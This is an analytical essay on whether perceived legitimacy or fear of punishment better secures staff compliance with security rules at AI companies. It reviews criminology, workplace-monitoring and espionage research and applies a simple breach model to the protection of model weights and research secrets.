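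Tyler calls this last kind of behaviour voluntary deference. He distinguishes it from ordinary compliance, which is how often people follow the rules overall. An AI company can get a good deal of ordinary compliance from logs and locked doors, but it needs voluntary deference to protect what its engineers know.

Staff's existing views of a rule's legitimacy may also partly shape whether they feel fairly treated. David Smith, a criminologist, suggested that people may start with a view of the police and interpret each encounter to fit it. Likewise, an engineer who joined an AI company because they believed in its mission might find almost any procedure fair, while a disillusioned colleague might find the same procedure insulting. Surveys would then find that staff who feel fairly treated also tend to see the rules as legitimate, even if improving the procedure changed nobody's view of them.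 Whether legitimacy predicts rule-following better than punishment does is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### The employer, the security team and the rule

Staff may accept one authority at work and reject another. Tyler reports that employees generally saw company policies as unfair but thought their supervisors applied them fairly. The reverse must also happen, where staff support the company's security policy but can't stand the people enforcing it.

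Colquitt describes three studies that compared how well an organisation's fairness and a supervisor's fairness predicted voluntary help for each of them. In 18 of 28 comparisons, the fairness of either party predicted help for that party better than help for the other. But all three studies suggested that a supervisor's fairness predicted even help for the organisation better than the organisation's own fairness did. If this carries over to security, which none of the studies tested, the person who answers access requests may matter more than the wording of the policy.

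The way a rule is applied can also differ from the way it is written. Smith studied the London police in the early 1980s and found that officers followed "working rules" that could diverge from the law, and used "presentational rules" to keep up appearances. Bottoms and Tankebe suspect that this did not fool the residents who dealt with those officers. If a company has a strict written policy but quietly grants many exceptions, staff will judge the exceptions as well as the policy.

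### Three difficult cases

Perceived legitimacy is clearest when staff follow a rule they disagree with because they believe the company is entitled to make it. For example, a researcher with this belief may think a ban on personal phones in the lab is foolish but leave the phone outside anyway. A researcher who brings the phone in whenever the guard is away follows the rule only out of fear. The company can't tell these motives apart by watching the door while the guard is there, because both researchers leave their phones outside then.

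Suppose an engineer who strongly supports secrecy shares a password with a colleague to save ten minutes, and says "it's only for today, and we both have clearance anyway". That is a neutralisation, a justification that lets someone break a rule without guilt. Someone who did not see the rule as binding would feel no guilt about breaking it and would hardly need the excuse. So the engineer may well accept the rule but find it too inconvenient, in which case a quicker way to get access would probably help more than another talk about why security matters. An engineer who shares passwords without a second thought, and is puzzled that anyone minds, probably does not see the password rule as binding.

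Another employee accepts secrecy about model weights but not about safety failures. These views are consistent in Beetham's account, where people expect those in power to serve a general interest and not merely their own. Keeping weights from criminals protects the public as well as the company, whereas hiding a failed safety test may protect only the company. A survey question about "confidentiality rules" in general would miss this distinction. On a five-point scale, this employee might rate secrecy about weights five and secrecy about safety failures one, for an average of three. A colleague who is lukewarm about both would also average three, but would probably be less careful with the weights and less likely to tell anyone about a failed safety test.

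## Whether legitimacy predicts rule-following better than punishment

In most surveys that compare the two, perceived legitimacy predicts rule-following better than fear of punishment does, though neither predicts it very well. Nearly all of these surveys cover small, everyday rules. For an AI company, they are much more relevant to careless talk about a training method than to the theft of model weights, because they probably included few people, if any, who would attempt something so serious.

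### Surveys that measured both

In his best-known study, Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 about everyday laws, such as those on speeding, parking and shoplifting, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, reports that people's belief in the law's legitimacy and their own moral views both predicted obedience better than their estimate of the risk of getting caught.

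A later survey of 1,653 New Yorkers gives an idea of how large these effects are. It asked people how often they obeyed the law, how legitimate they thought the police were, how well the police performed and how likely punishment was. The researchers then calculated a standardised coefficient for each factor. This is the average rise in obedience, in standard deviations, when the factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between one person and the average.) The coefficient was 0.13 for legitimacy and 0.08 for each of the other two. If the factors don't overlap, squaring a coefficient gives the share of the differences between people that the factor explains:

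- legitimacy: 0.13² ≈ 1.7%
- risk of punishment: 0.08² ≈ 0.6%
- police performance: 0.08² ≈ 0.6%

These shares add up to 2.9%, close to the 3% that Tyler reports for all three factors together, so the assumption seems reasonable. Legitimacy explains two to three times as much as fear of punishment. But about 97% of the differences in how well New Yorkers obey the law come from something else.

Legitimacy was a better predictor in workplaces. Tyler and the management scholar Steven Blader surveyed 540 employees of a multinational bank for a 2005 paper, and they describe the survey in an article for New York University's Stern School of Business. The employees had been with the bank for 13 years and earned $84,000 on average, so they resembled AI engineers at least in being well paid and having something to lose. To measure fear of punishment, Tyler and Blader asked how closely supervisors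 watched whether staff followed the rules, and how much it would hurt to be caught breaking one.

In *Armed and Dangerous*, Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007) made a similar comparison among 209 American police officers and federal agents and 210 soldiers serving in Iraq. Like staff with access to model weights, these groups do sensitive work that their superiors often can't watch. The table gives the coefficients from all these surveys. "Unobserved" means following the rules even when nobody would know.

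| Group | Behaviour | Legitimacy | Punishment and reward | Differences explained by all factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorkers | Obeying the law | 0.13 | 0.08 | 3% |
| Bankers | Following rules | 0.28 | 0.02 | 8% |
| Bankers | Following rules unobserved | 0.37 | 0.06 | 14% |
| Police and federal agents | Following rules | 0.28 | −0.05 | 12% |
| Police and federal agents | Following rules unobserved | 0.34 | −0.02 | 27% |
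| Soldiers | Following rules | 0.55 | 0.09 | 41% |
| Soldiers | Following rules unobserved | 0.56 | 0.18 | 49% |

Squaring the bankers' coefficients for unobserved behaviour gives about 14% for legitimacy and 0.4% for punishment and reward, which at face value strongly favours legitimacy. Among the soldiers, however, rewards and punishments significantly predicted whether they followed policies when unobserved. This is odd, because unobserved behaviour can't be punished. Perhaps some soldiers doubted that they were ever unobserved.

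Legitimacy is different from agreement. Whether the police and federal agents met the requirements of their jobs depended mostly on whether they shared the organisation's moral values (coefficient 0.48). The coefficient for legitimacy was 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

Tyler and Blader's second survey was much bigger and supported legitimacy less strongly. It covered 4,430 employees at organisations across the United States, some of whom were rated by 831 supervisors, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*. This time, employees who expected supervisors to notice their behaviour followed the rules more on every measure. Tyler and Blader also compared legitimacy and shared values, taken together, with detection and its consequences. Legitimacy and shared values were better at predicting unobserved rule-following and preventing deliberate rule-breaking,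 but detection and its consequences better predicted ordinary compliance, which Tyler and Blader had not expected.

The supervisors' ratings were a check on whether employees overstated their own rule-following. Tyler and Blader concluded from the two studies together that values generally have the stronger influence. But supervisors can't easily rate what employees do when no supervisor is around, and the claim about legitimacy matters most for that behaviour.

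Other figures also suggest a smaller gap between legitimacy and punishment than the bankers' results do. Tyler cites an estimate from his earlier workplace research with Blader that incentives at work account for around 10% of the differences in employees' behaviour, about as much as legitimacy explained among the bankers. The samples and questions differed, so the similar figures don't prove that incentives and legitimacy matter equally, but they do suggest that the near-zero result for punishment at the bank was not typical.

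### Security rules in particular

Studies of information security mostly reach the same conclusion. Jai-Yeol Son's 2011 survey of 602 American employees found that motives rooted in their own values explained significantly more of the variation in compliance with security rules than sanctions did. *Understanding Compliance with Internet Use Policy* (Li, Sarathy and Zhang, 2010) reported a similar result for workplace internet rules. Fair treatment made employees more willing to comply, both directly and by strengthening their belief that misusing the internet was wrong. A 2014 follow-up, *Exploring the effects of organizational justice, personal ethics and sanction*, also compares approaches based on values and sanctions.

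This is good evidence that something other than fear matters, but weaker evidence that legitimacy does. Li and colleagues measured fairness and personal morals, and an employee who thinks internet misuse is wrong may be following their own conscience rather than accepting the employer's authority. The distinction matters because many security rules have no obvious moral content.

Surveys also can't show what would happen if a company changed how it treated people, but an experiment can test this in hypothetical situations. Willison and colleagues gave 968 American professionals four short stories each, in which an employee of a large financial institution considers stealing a supervisor's password to read the whole department's performance evaluations. The researchers varied whether the employee had faced an unfair procedure or reward, how likely and how severe punishment was, and whether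 the employee had an excuse ready. Then they asked participants how likely they would be to do the same.

An unfair procedure raised the stated intention to steal the password by 0.150 points. After an unfair procedure, a high chance of punishment lowered that intention by 0.175 points. Severe punishment had no significant effect, and neither did an unfair reward once the analysis included punishment and excuses. Two excuses, both neutralisations, strengthened the effect of an unfair procedure: that the company deserved it (0.116) and that years of good behaviour had earned the employee a lapse (0.162).

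So a high chance of punishment slightly more than cancelled out the effect of unfair treatment. That doesn't fit the idea that fear of punishment matters much less than fairness. The experiment didn't measure legitimacy, though, and fairness is only assumed to produce it.

All of these effects are small. Willison and colleagues calculated that together they changed intentions by 5.8% of the scale, which they treated as having a range of 12 points. But the average answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the coefficients seem to belong to that shorter scale, which would make the combined effect roughly three times as large. Either way, what people said they would do depended mostly on something other than the story.

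Researchers disagree about whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters rule-breaking. Willison and colleagues found that certainty mattered and severity didn't. *Understanding the violation of IS security policy in organizations*, a survey of 185 employees, found the reverse. Co-workers' behaviour and social pressure also significantly affected whether these employees intended to break the rules. Because results vary this much between studies, it makes sense to look at meta-analyses, which pool many of them.

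In *Seeing the forest and the trees* (2017), Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy pooled 25 quantitative studies of compliance with security policies and sorted 105 possible influences into 17 categories. They found that attitudes, norms and beliefs were important, and that rewards and punishment had a relatively weak link to compliance. Compliance was better with general security policies than with specific ones, such as rules about antivirus software. In 2019 Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot extended the work to 95 papers and 401 influences in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, citing the field's competing theories and inconsistent findings.

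Punishment does improve rule-following, though weakly. In a 2019 meta-analysis that covered only deterrence, Simon Trang and Benedikt Brendel found that sanctions reduce violations of security policy overall, and that deterrence theory predicts behaviour better in studies of malicious acts than in studies of harmless or careless ones. Most surveys of rule-following cover harmless or careless acts, so AI companies that rely on them may underestimate how well punishment works against people who mean harm.

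Research on corporate crime supports the same doubt. The criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues noted that few researchers had compared punitive strategies with self-regulation. When Simpson's team asked managers about hypothetical offences, credible legal sanctions were among the most effective deterrents. Another study, *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, tested whether fair treatment and legitimacy predict how firms behave towards environmental law. Fair treatment and legitimacy mattered only when people dealt directly with the regulator.

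If that is also true inside companies, the security team's fairness might strongly influence the few dozen engineers who regularly ask the team for access to the weights. It would have much less effect on the thousands of employees who know research secrets and whose only contact with the team is a yearly training video. That would weaken the claim about legitimacy, because technical enforcement protects secrets much less well than weights, so protecting secrets depends more on employees' willingness to follow the rules.

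### Evidence about what people did

Almost all the evidence so far is self-reported. In a 1990 field study, Jerald Greenberg instead measured how much property went missing. A manufacturer had temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of its plants after losing contracts. Management fully explained the reasons and expressed regret at one plant, but gave only a short and rather cold announcement at the other. A third plant kept its normal pay.

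Theft rose at both plants during the pay cut and fell when normal pay returned, but it rose less where management had explained the cut properly. Greenberg didn't rely on employees' own reports of theft, which makes this some of the best evidence that considerate treatment changes behaviour. However, there was only one plant for each version of the announcement, so some other difference between the plants could have contributed. He also didn't compare a good explanation with a threat of punishment, so the study doesn't show which reduces theft more.

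Tyler and colleagues assessed how legitimate drivers arrested for drink-driving in Australia thought the law was, then checked police records for the next two years. Police re-arrested 3.3% of the drivers who saw the law as highly legitimate and 15.6% of those who didn't. The drivers were part of an experiment that varied how their cases were handled, but it didn't assign their views of the law. Drivers who saw the law as legitimate may also have drunk less, had steadier jobs or been easier to persuade to take a taxi.

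Tyler also cites a 1960s experiment that comes closer to comparing legitimacy with punishment directly. Richard Schwartz and Sonya Orleans found that appeals to taxpayers' values increased tax compliance more than threats of punishment did. But here too, an appeal to values may work through conscience without changing anyone's view of the tax authority.

John McCluskey analyzed observers' records of police encounters in Indiana and Florida to see whether people did as officers asked. He found that commands, handcuffs and arrests did little to secure obedience early in an encounter. Later in the encounter, people were about twice as likely to resist with each extra step on an index of coercion. They were more likely to comply when officers followed fair procedures, such as seeking information before deciding. However, officers may use more force on people who already seem likely to resist,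 which would make force look worse than it is.

In 2022 David Weisburd and colleagues reported a randomised trial at 120 crime hot spots in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some officers received a week of intensive training in procedural justice and others did not. The trained officers treated people more respectfully and made fewer arrests, and reported crime at their hot spots fell by 14% compared with the others. But residents did not see the police as significantly more legitimate or more procedurally just.

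This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a security team fairly, but it doesn't fit easily with Tyler's theory that fair treatment increases legitimacy, which in turn increases compliance. Crime fell here with no measurable change in legitimacy. The survey may have missed a real change, since most residents of a hot spot never speak to an officer. Alternatively, respectful officers may have provoked fewer people. An AI company might not mind which explanation is right if fair treatment reduces breaches, but it matters for the claim at issue, which is about what staff believe.

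### Why the surveys may mislead

In 2017, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the evidence on whether fair treatment leads people to obey the law. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the authorities as legitimate and to report obeying the law, but they objected that researchers had not shown these links to be causal. Something else, such as a person's upbringing or general attitude to authority, could produce all three.

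Most surveys of rule-following measure employees' beliefs about the rules and their self-reported behaviour in the same questionnaire, on the same day. Someone in a good mood, or someone who likes to give respectable answers, will rate the company as fair, the rules as legitimate and their own conduct as good. Part of the correlation between legitimacy and rule-following therefore reflects how people answer questionnaires.

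Some of the questions about legitimacy and compliance also overlap. To measure legitimacy, Tyler and Blader asked the bankers whether they agreed that "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". To measure compliance, they asked how often employees followed the policies their supervisor had set. The answers to those two questions are likely to be related. The questions about punishment lack this advantage, because a person can expect to be caught and still have no particular view about obedience.

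In a survey of 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles about their dealings with police and courts, procedural justice and two measures of the outcome explained 69% of the variation in willingness to accept a decision. They explained only 3% of the variation in whether people said they did as they were told. Tyler interprets this as a sign that fairness produces willing acceptance rather than mere obedience. That may be right, but the gap would also be expected if attitudes predict other attitudes far better than they predict conduct.

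The soldiers' results deserve the same suspicion. Legitimacy and the other factors explained up to 49% of the differences in their behaviour, compared with 3% among New Yorkers. Army life may well make legitimacy more important, but the soldiers were invited to fill in the questionnaire by commanders who were willing to take part, and nobody knows how many declined. The answers were anonymous, though a soldier in a combat unit might not have been entirely sure of that.

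Breaking a rule could also lead people to see it as less legitimate. An engineer who has been sharing passwords for a year has a reason to decide that the password rule is silly. If that opinion formed only after the violations began, making the rule more legitimate would not have prevented them.

Tyler and Jeffrey Fagan interviewed 830 New Yorkers twice, which should help separate cause from effect. People who experienced fair treatment by the police between the interviews came to see them as more legitimate, even after the analysis allowed for their earlier opinions. This is decent evidence that fair treatment increases legitimacy. The evidence that legitimacy makes people more willing to help the police is weaker. Legitimacy at the second interview predicted willingness to help at that same interview, but legitimacy at the first added almost nothing. People's recent opinion may simply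 be what matters, but because it was measured at the same time as their willingness to help, it is unclear which came first.

All of this suggests that surveys overstate the effect of legitimacy on rule-following. They may also understate the effect of punishment, because a survey can detect the effect of something only if it varies from person to person. If everyone at a bank expects to lose their job for stealing, their answers about theft and punishment will be almost identical, and fear of punishment will appear to explain almost nothing. Yet theft might rise a great deal if the bank announced that it would no longer punish anyone. Willison and colleagues similarly suggest that employees may already know how severe the punishment is, so that only their beliefs about its likelihood vary.

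In his most recent general assessment in this literature, Tyler (2015) concludes fairly cautiously that legitimacy shapes behaviour related to the law "as well as or better than" concern about punishment. Given the likely biases, "as well as" is the safer claim for ordinary compliance. The case for "better" is stronger for rule-following that nobody can observe and for voluntary help such as reporting a problem. In the New York survey, the coefficient for legitimacy was 0.13 for obeying the law and 0.29 for cooperating with the police, while the coefficients for fear of punishment differed little, at 0.08 and 0.11.

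### From minor violations to a rare theft

Even a perfect survey of ordinary rule-following would provide little direct evidence about the theft of model weights, because thieves are so rare. In the illustrative breach model, one in a thousand people with access to the weights tries to steal them each year. At that rate, the expected number of thieves in a survey of 540 people is about 0.5, and most such surveys would include none. Any thief who did take part would also have good reason to lie.

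An experiment would need a huge number of people. Suppose that a company wanted to know whether fairer rules halve the rate of attempts, from 0.001 a year to 0.0005. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, it would need roughly this many people in each group for a year:

7.84 × (0.001 + 0.0005) ÷ (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000

The figure 7.84 comes from the chosen statistical power and significance level. The study would need 94,000 people in total, all with access to the weights, and giving that many people access would be poor security. Researchers therefore study password sharing, internet use and stated intentions, and others have to infer insider risk at AI developers from those results.

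Stated intentions are weak evidence for the inference. In the experiment by Willison and colleagues, about 53% of participants gave a non-zero chance that they would steal the supervisor's password, but it is implausible that half of all professionals would really do it. Their answers probably reflect something like sympathy for the employee in the story, and unfairness may increase sympathy much more readily than it increases actual theft.

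A reasonable argument still supports extending the survey results to serious theft. Suppose that employees' levels of temptation form a bell curve, and that the half at or above the average sometimes share a password. Only one in a thousand, those at least 3.09 standard deviations above the average, are tempted enough to try to steal the weights.

Now suppose that the company becomes noticeably fairer. Among the bankers, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.32 in legitimacy, and a rise of one in legitimacy went with a rise of 0.37 in unobserved rule-following. If both links are causal, the effect of fairness is the product:

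0.32 × 0.37 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

If everyone's temptation falls by that amount, the results are:

| Act | Share of staff before | Share of staff after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a password | 50% | 45% | about a tenth |
| Trying to steal the weights | 0.10% | 0.066% | about a third |

So an effect that looks trivial in a survey could prevent a third of thefts, because a bell curve is very thin at its far end and a small shift moves a large proportion of the people there back below the threshold for stealing. Critics who dismiss small coefficients tend to miss this point in favour of legitimacy. It applies equally to punishment, however, because anything that slightly reduces everyone's temptation will reduce rare acts by a larger proportion than common ones.

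The calculation also depends on thieves being ordinary employees who are unusually tempted. An engineer who copies research files after a bad performance review may fit that description, but a planted agent doesn't. If half of all attempts come from planted agents, attempts fall by a sixth instead of a third, and none of the attempts most likely to succeed are prevented.

Punishment may matter most for people whose moral beliefs don't already hold them back. In research on adolescents and young adults that Tyler quotes, Bradley Wright and colleagues found that the threat of sanctions is irrelevant to people whose beliefs do. Most employees presumably wouldn't steal the weights even if they were certain to get away with it, so their answers pull the average effect of punishment towards zero. The average is therefore a poor guide to how punishment affects the few whose beliefs don't hold them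 back.

Tyler proposes relying mainly on people's values and keeping punishment as a backup for a small group who are "unable or unwilling to act on their values". That is sensible for a police force, because a small group can commit only a limited number of burglaries. But at an AI company, one such person with access to the model weights could cause more harm than all the minor violations that legitimacy prevents.

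## When monitoring and sanctions make insider risk worse

A company can't identify in advance the few employees whom only punishment would restrain, so it has to watch and threaten everybody, including the large majority who would have behaved well anyway. If that makes the majority a little less careful or loyal, insider risk could increase overall. This seems to happen, though not reliably, and it depends a good deal on what the company watches.

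### How a control could backfire

Psychologists call the urge to resist a control that feels like a threat to one's freedom reactance. An engineer who never cared about a file-sharing site may start looking for a way to reach it once the company blocks it. Because the restriction itself provokes the urge, even someone who gets on well with the security team can feel it.

Monitoring can also signal distrust. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) describes the argument that employees who take monitoring as a sign of their employer's distrust may mistreat the employer in return, to restore the balance.

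Constant monitoring may also make people feel less responsible for what they do. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of agency*, argue that monitoring weakens employees' sense that their conduct is their own choice, which makes it easier for them to set their morals aside. An engineer might reason that if copying a file were a problem, the software would have stopped it. Thiel and colleagues found support for their argument in a workplace sample and an experiment. Employees who thought their organisation fair overall were less affected.

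Finally, monitoring may replace internal motives with external ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes work by the economists James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and colleagues. They distinguish employees who cheat whenever they gain from it and employees who hold back out of conscience and goodwill towards the employer. Strict monitoring restrains the first group but may erode the goodwill of the second, who then have less reason to behave when nobody is watching.

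These mechanisms need different remedies. A good explanation might ease distrust, for example, but it would have little effect on an engineer who has come to treat security as the software's job.

### A field test in Portugal

Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, followed employees after their company began monitoring internet use. At first the employees did less cyberloafing, which is personal internet use in working hours, because they worried more about sanctions and their privacy. They also became less willing to help in ways their jobs didn't require. Four months after the monitoring began, the reduction in cyberloafing had disappeared, but the loss of goodwill towards the company remained.

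Culverhouse's *Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?* (2024), an account from the University of Alabama business school, where Siponen works, identifies the company as a Portuguese software developer. It says the deterrent effect lasted about a month and suggests that employees probably noticed that no major sanctions were coming. Its examples of the lost goodwill are praising the company to outsiders and defending its property. Losing the second should worry a security team, which needs colleagues to speak up when they see something odd.

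The study covered only one company, was not a fully randomised experiment, and looked at cyberloafing, which is a very minor form of misconduct. The company also never carried out its threat, so the results are limited evidence about monitoring backed by real penalties. Still, a security team that checked its figures after three weeks would have called the monitoring a success, because it would have seen misuse fall and probably would not have measured goodwill.

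Most research has the same gap. The paper's online appendix, *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, lists 53 empirical studies of deterrence at work from 2000 to 2022. All examine whether deterrence reduces misconduct, but only one examines whether the effect lasts. Two examine side effects, and neither examines whether those last. All but four studies rely entirely on employees' self-reports.

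### Does monitoring lead to more misuse?

Posey, Bennett and colleagues (2011) surveyed 439 people working in banking, finance and insurance for *When computer monitoring backfires*, one of the two studies of side effects. They found that monitoring increased abuse of the employer's computers but not antisocial behaviour. The statistical path ran from monitoring to a sense of invaded privacy, then to a belief that the company's procedures were unfair, and then to a belief that its rewards were unfair. Both kinds of perceived unfairness predicted computer abuse.

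Posey and colleagues interpret the correlation between monitoring and abuse as evidence that monitoring causes abuse, but a survey taken at one time can't rule out the reverse. Banks whose staff have misused their systems have good reason to install more monitoring.

*A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* also lists a 2015 study by Paul Lowry and colleagues on reactive computer abuse, which employees commit in response to stricter security policies. The severity, certainty and speed of punishment had no significant influence on it. That makes sense if employees are already angry about the control, since a threat of punishment would give them more to be angry about.

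The 2010 survey on workplace internet rules by Li and colleagues also contains some of the best evidence that sanctions can displace people's moral reasons for following rules. Harsh sanctions encouraged compliance only among employees who had very weak moral objections to misusing the internet. Among those with moderate or strong objections, expecting harsh sanctions was associated with a lower intention to comply. If the relationship is causal, a company that imposes harsher penalties to deter the employees it worries about also makes its more conscientious employees less likely to comply.

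In 2017 Lara Khansa and colleagues asked employees about their intentions to cyberloaf, then asked again after telling them to imagine that their company had just announced monitoring. Before the announcement, their intentions depended mostly on their own past habits and on what others did. Afterwards, perceived risk and excuses for cyberloafing (neutralisations) also mattered. The announcement seems to have made employees think about cyberloafing more deliberately, though they only imagined it.

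Siegel and colleagues pooled 70 samples from studies of electronic monitoring. The correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, such as cyberloafing and breaking workplace norms, was 0.09, based on 11 samples. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), and was practically unrelated to performance (−0.01).

The average correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and misconduct explains under 1% of the differences in misconduct. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in nearly three settings out of ten. Only one of the studies of counterproductive behaviour took place in a laboratory, and in most of the others it is unclear whether the monitoring or the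 misconduct came first.

A field experiment that measured theft found no effect of monitoring on it. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports that researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored their mistakes, but not their punctuality or theft. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalty. About 10% of them stole, with or without monitoring. The researchers think the students were retaliating for the distrust. If so, they did it by turning up late rather than by stealing more.

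Ordinary monitoring seems more likely to lead to small acts of retaliation, with no change in theft, than to a wave of angry engineers stealing model weights. But small retaliation can matter for research secrets, where talking a bit too freely is a breach.

### When watching and punishing work

Punishment can influence people who only hear about it. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* includes only one study of lasting effects, by Przemysław Hensel and Agnieszka Kacprzak in 2021, which used company records instead of questionnaires. After the company punished employees for breaking its internet policy, both they and their unpunished colleagues changed their behaviour, and the change lasted for the three months until the data ended. There was no control group, so something else at the company might have contributed. Still, deterrence faded at the Portuguese company,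 where employees saw no punishment, which suggests that seeing punishment may help deterrence last.

Khansa and colleagues found in 2018 that technical controls reduced employees' intention to cyberloaf (use the internet for personal reasons at work), but also reduced their loyalty. In an analysis of a company's internet filter, Glassman and colleagues compared blocking sites, setting quotas and making employees confirm that they wanted to proceed. Confirmation reduced cyberloafing most. This fits the idea that people behave better when a control leaves the decision, and so the responsibility, with them. A confirmation prompt would not stop a determined thief from taking the weights file, but it might help a researcher who is about to send a document to the wrong person.

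Less encouragingly for AI companies, D'Arcy and Hovav found in 2009 that monitoring deterred people with good computer skills less than it deterred others.

Staff may also welcome some monitoring because it protects them. If a weights file leaks and a log shows that only four of the 200 people with access opened it, the other 196 are largely free of suspicion, and the four have a record of what they did. Evidence that employees think this way is thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. Monitoring for performance or loss prevention was associated with worse attitudes at work (a correlation of −0.20), whereas monitoring for safety or administrative records was associated with very slightly better ones (0.05). But the second figure comes from only three samples, and it suggests that employees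 tolerate such monitoring more than they welcome it.

### What makes monitoring acceptable

Whether staff accept or resent monitoring plausibly depends on several of its features. The correlations below, from Ravid and colleagues, show how each feature relates to whether people see monitoring as fair.

| Condition | What it could mean at an AI company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Staff learn what the company will log before it starts | More openness about monitoring: 0.22 |
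| Stated purpose | The company says it is looking for copying of weights and uses the logs for nothing else | Mixed |
| Proportion | Logs cover sensitive systems, not private life | More invasive monitoring: −0.16 |
| Equal application | Executives' access appears in the same log | Indirect, from research on fair procedures |
| Right of reply | An engineer can see a flagged record and explain it before the company acts | Indirect; more control over the monitoring: 0.26 |

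Some experimental evidence also supports keeping monitoring proportionate. In *Effects of computer surveillance on perceptions of privacy and procedural justice* (Alge, 2001), temporary workers did computer tasks under different kinds of surveillance. They found surveillance fairer and less invasive when it covered only job-relevant activities and when they had a say in it.

Stating the purpose of monitoring is the easiest condition for companies to meet, but it may achieve the least. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which the usual justifications did not make people see a company that monitored heavily as more ethical. In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, Siegel, König and Jörg published their hypotheses in advance and surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations. More monitoring was associated with more stress.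 They expected this association to be weaker where workers saw the monitoring as helpful, where team leaders consulted them, or where the works council (an elected staff body) had influence. None of these factors made a detectable difference.

The German result is hard to reconcile with Alge's. One possible reason is that Alge's workers had a real say, while in most companies someone two or three levels up decides. Blue-collar workers in Germany also differ greatly from AI engineers, who can leave more easily. Even so, a company should not assume that a well-written explanation or a consultation exercise will make intrusive monitoring acceptable. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring was associated with stress (0.19) regardless of its purpose, at least among the purposes researchers had studied.

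Nearly all of this evidence concerns attitudes. It is reasonable to infer that staff who resent monitoring less will also retaliate less, but this doesn't apply to a planted agent, who may use advance notice to evade the controls. A company can limit that problem by announcing the type of control without the details, for example by telling staff that some files are decoys but not which ones.

### Weight servers and staff messages

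Monitoring the servers that hold model weights easily meets most of these conditions. It affects few people, it records a task rather than a private conversation, and any engineer can see its purpose. Reading staff messages, by contrast, affects everyone, and Ravid and colleagues put tracking the content of personal email in their most invasive category. *Monitoring what and how* (Jeske and Santuzzi, 2015), a survey of 190 student workers, found that close monitoring, including the recording of chats and phone calls, had significant negative effects on job satisfaction and commitment.

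The contrast between monitoring tasks and monitoring people is less firmly established than it looks. Ravid and colleagues found no significant difference in attitudes between the two. However, their "people" category combined cameras and location tracking with the monitoring of thoughts and feelings, which few researchers had studied.

Message monitoring also catches less. Siegel and colleagues note that checking internet use at work has become less important because employees can now use their own smartphones. Someone who means to leak a training method can also use a personal phone, or wait until after work.

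To estimate the size of this effect with the earlier breach model, suppose that the correlation of 0.09 is wholly causal, which is probably too pessimistic. It corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.18 standard deviations between monitored and unmonitored staff. On the model's bell curve of temptation, that gap would raise yearly theft attempts per person from 0.001 to about 0.0018 for weights and from 0.01 to about 0.016 for secrets. Suppose also that server monitoring halves the chance that a theft of weights succeeds, while message monitoring lowers the chance for secrets only from 0.9 to 0.85.

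| | Weight servers | Staff messages |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 200 | 2,000 |
| Yearly chance of an attempt, before and after | 0.001 → 0.0018 | 0.01 → 0.016 |
| Chance of success, before and after | 0.1 → 0.05 | 0.9 → 0.85 |
| Expected breaches a year, before and after | 0.02 → 0.018 | 18 → 27 |

If both kinds of monitoring cause the same amount of resentment, server monitoring still slightly reduces breaches, while message monitoring increases them by half. The inputs are invented, but the break-even points differ widely. Server monitoring increases breaches only if it more than doubles attempts (0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2), whereas message monitoring does so if it raises attempts by more than about 6% (0.9 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.06).

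Enforcement hardly conflicts with legitimacy when a company is protecting model weights, because effective controls can be narrow and easy to justify. The conflict is much greater for research secrets, because a company that wants to enforce silence has to monitor its staff's conversations. Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI-development work could resemble either case, depending largely on how many of its researchers' conversations it counts as critical work.

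## Insiders who act for money, grievance, status or a foreign state

A company whose ordinary employees accept its security rules is still exposed if the insiders who cause serious losses are a different sort of person. The fullest records of serious insiders come from espionage cases, and only a minority of those spies acted out of grievance, the motive that fair treatment should reduce most. Fair treatment was more likely to influence the people around the spies, who often noticed something but didn't report it.

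### Why Americans spied

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences. The cases come from a database at PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre for personnel security. Coders identified each person's only or main motive:

| Only or main motive | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
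|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All people | 68 | 74 | 67 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States. "Disgruntlement" means resentment or disappointment about how one has been treated, usually at work, and "ingratiation" means a wish to please someone.

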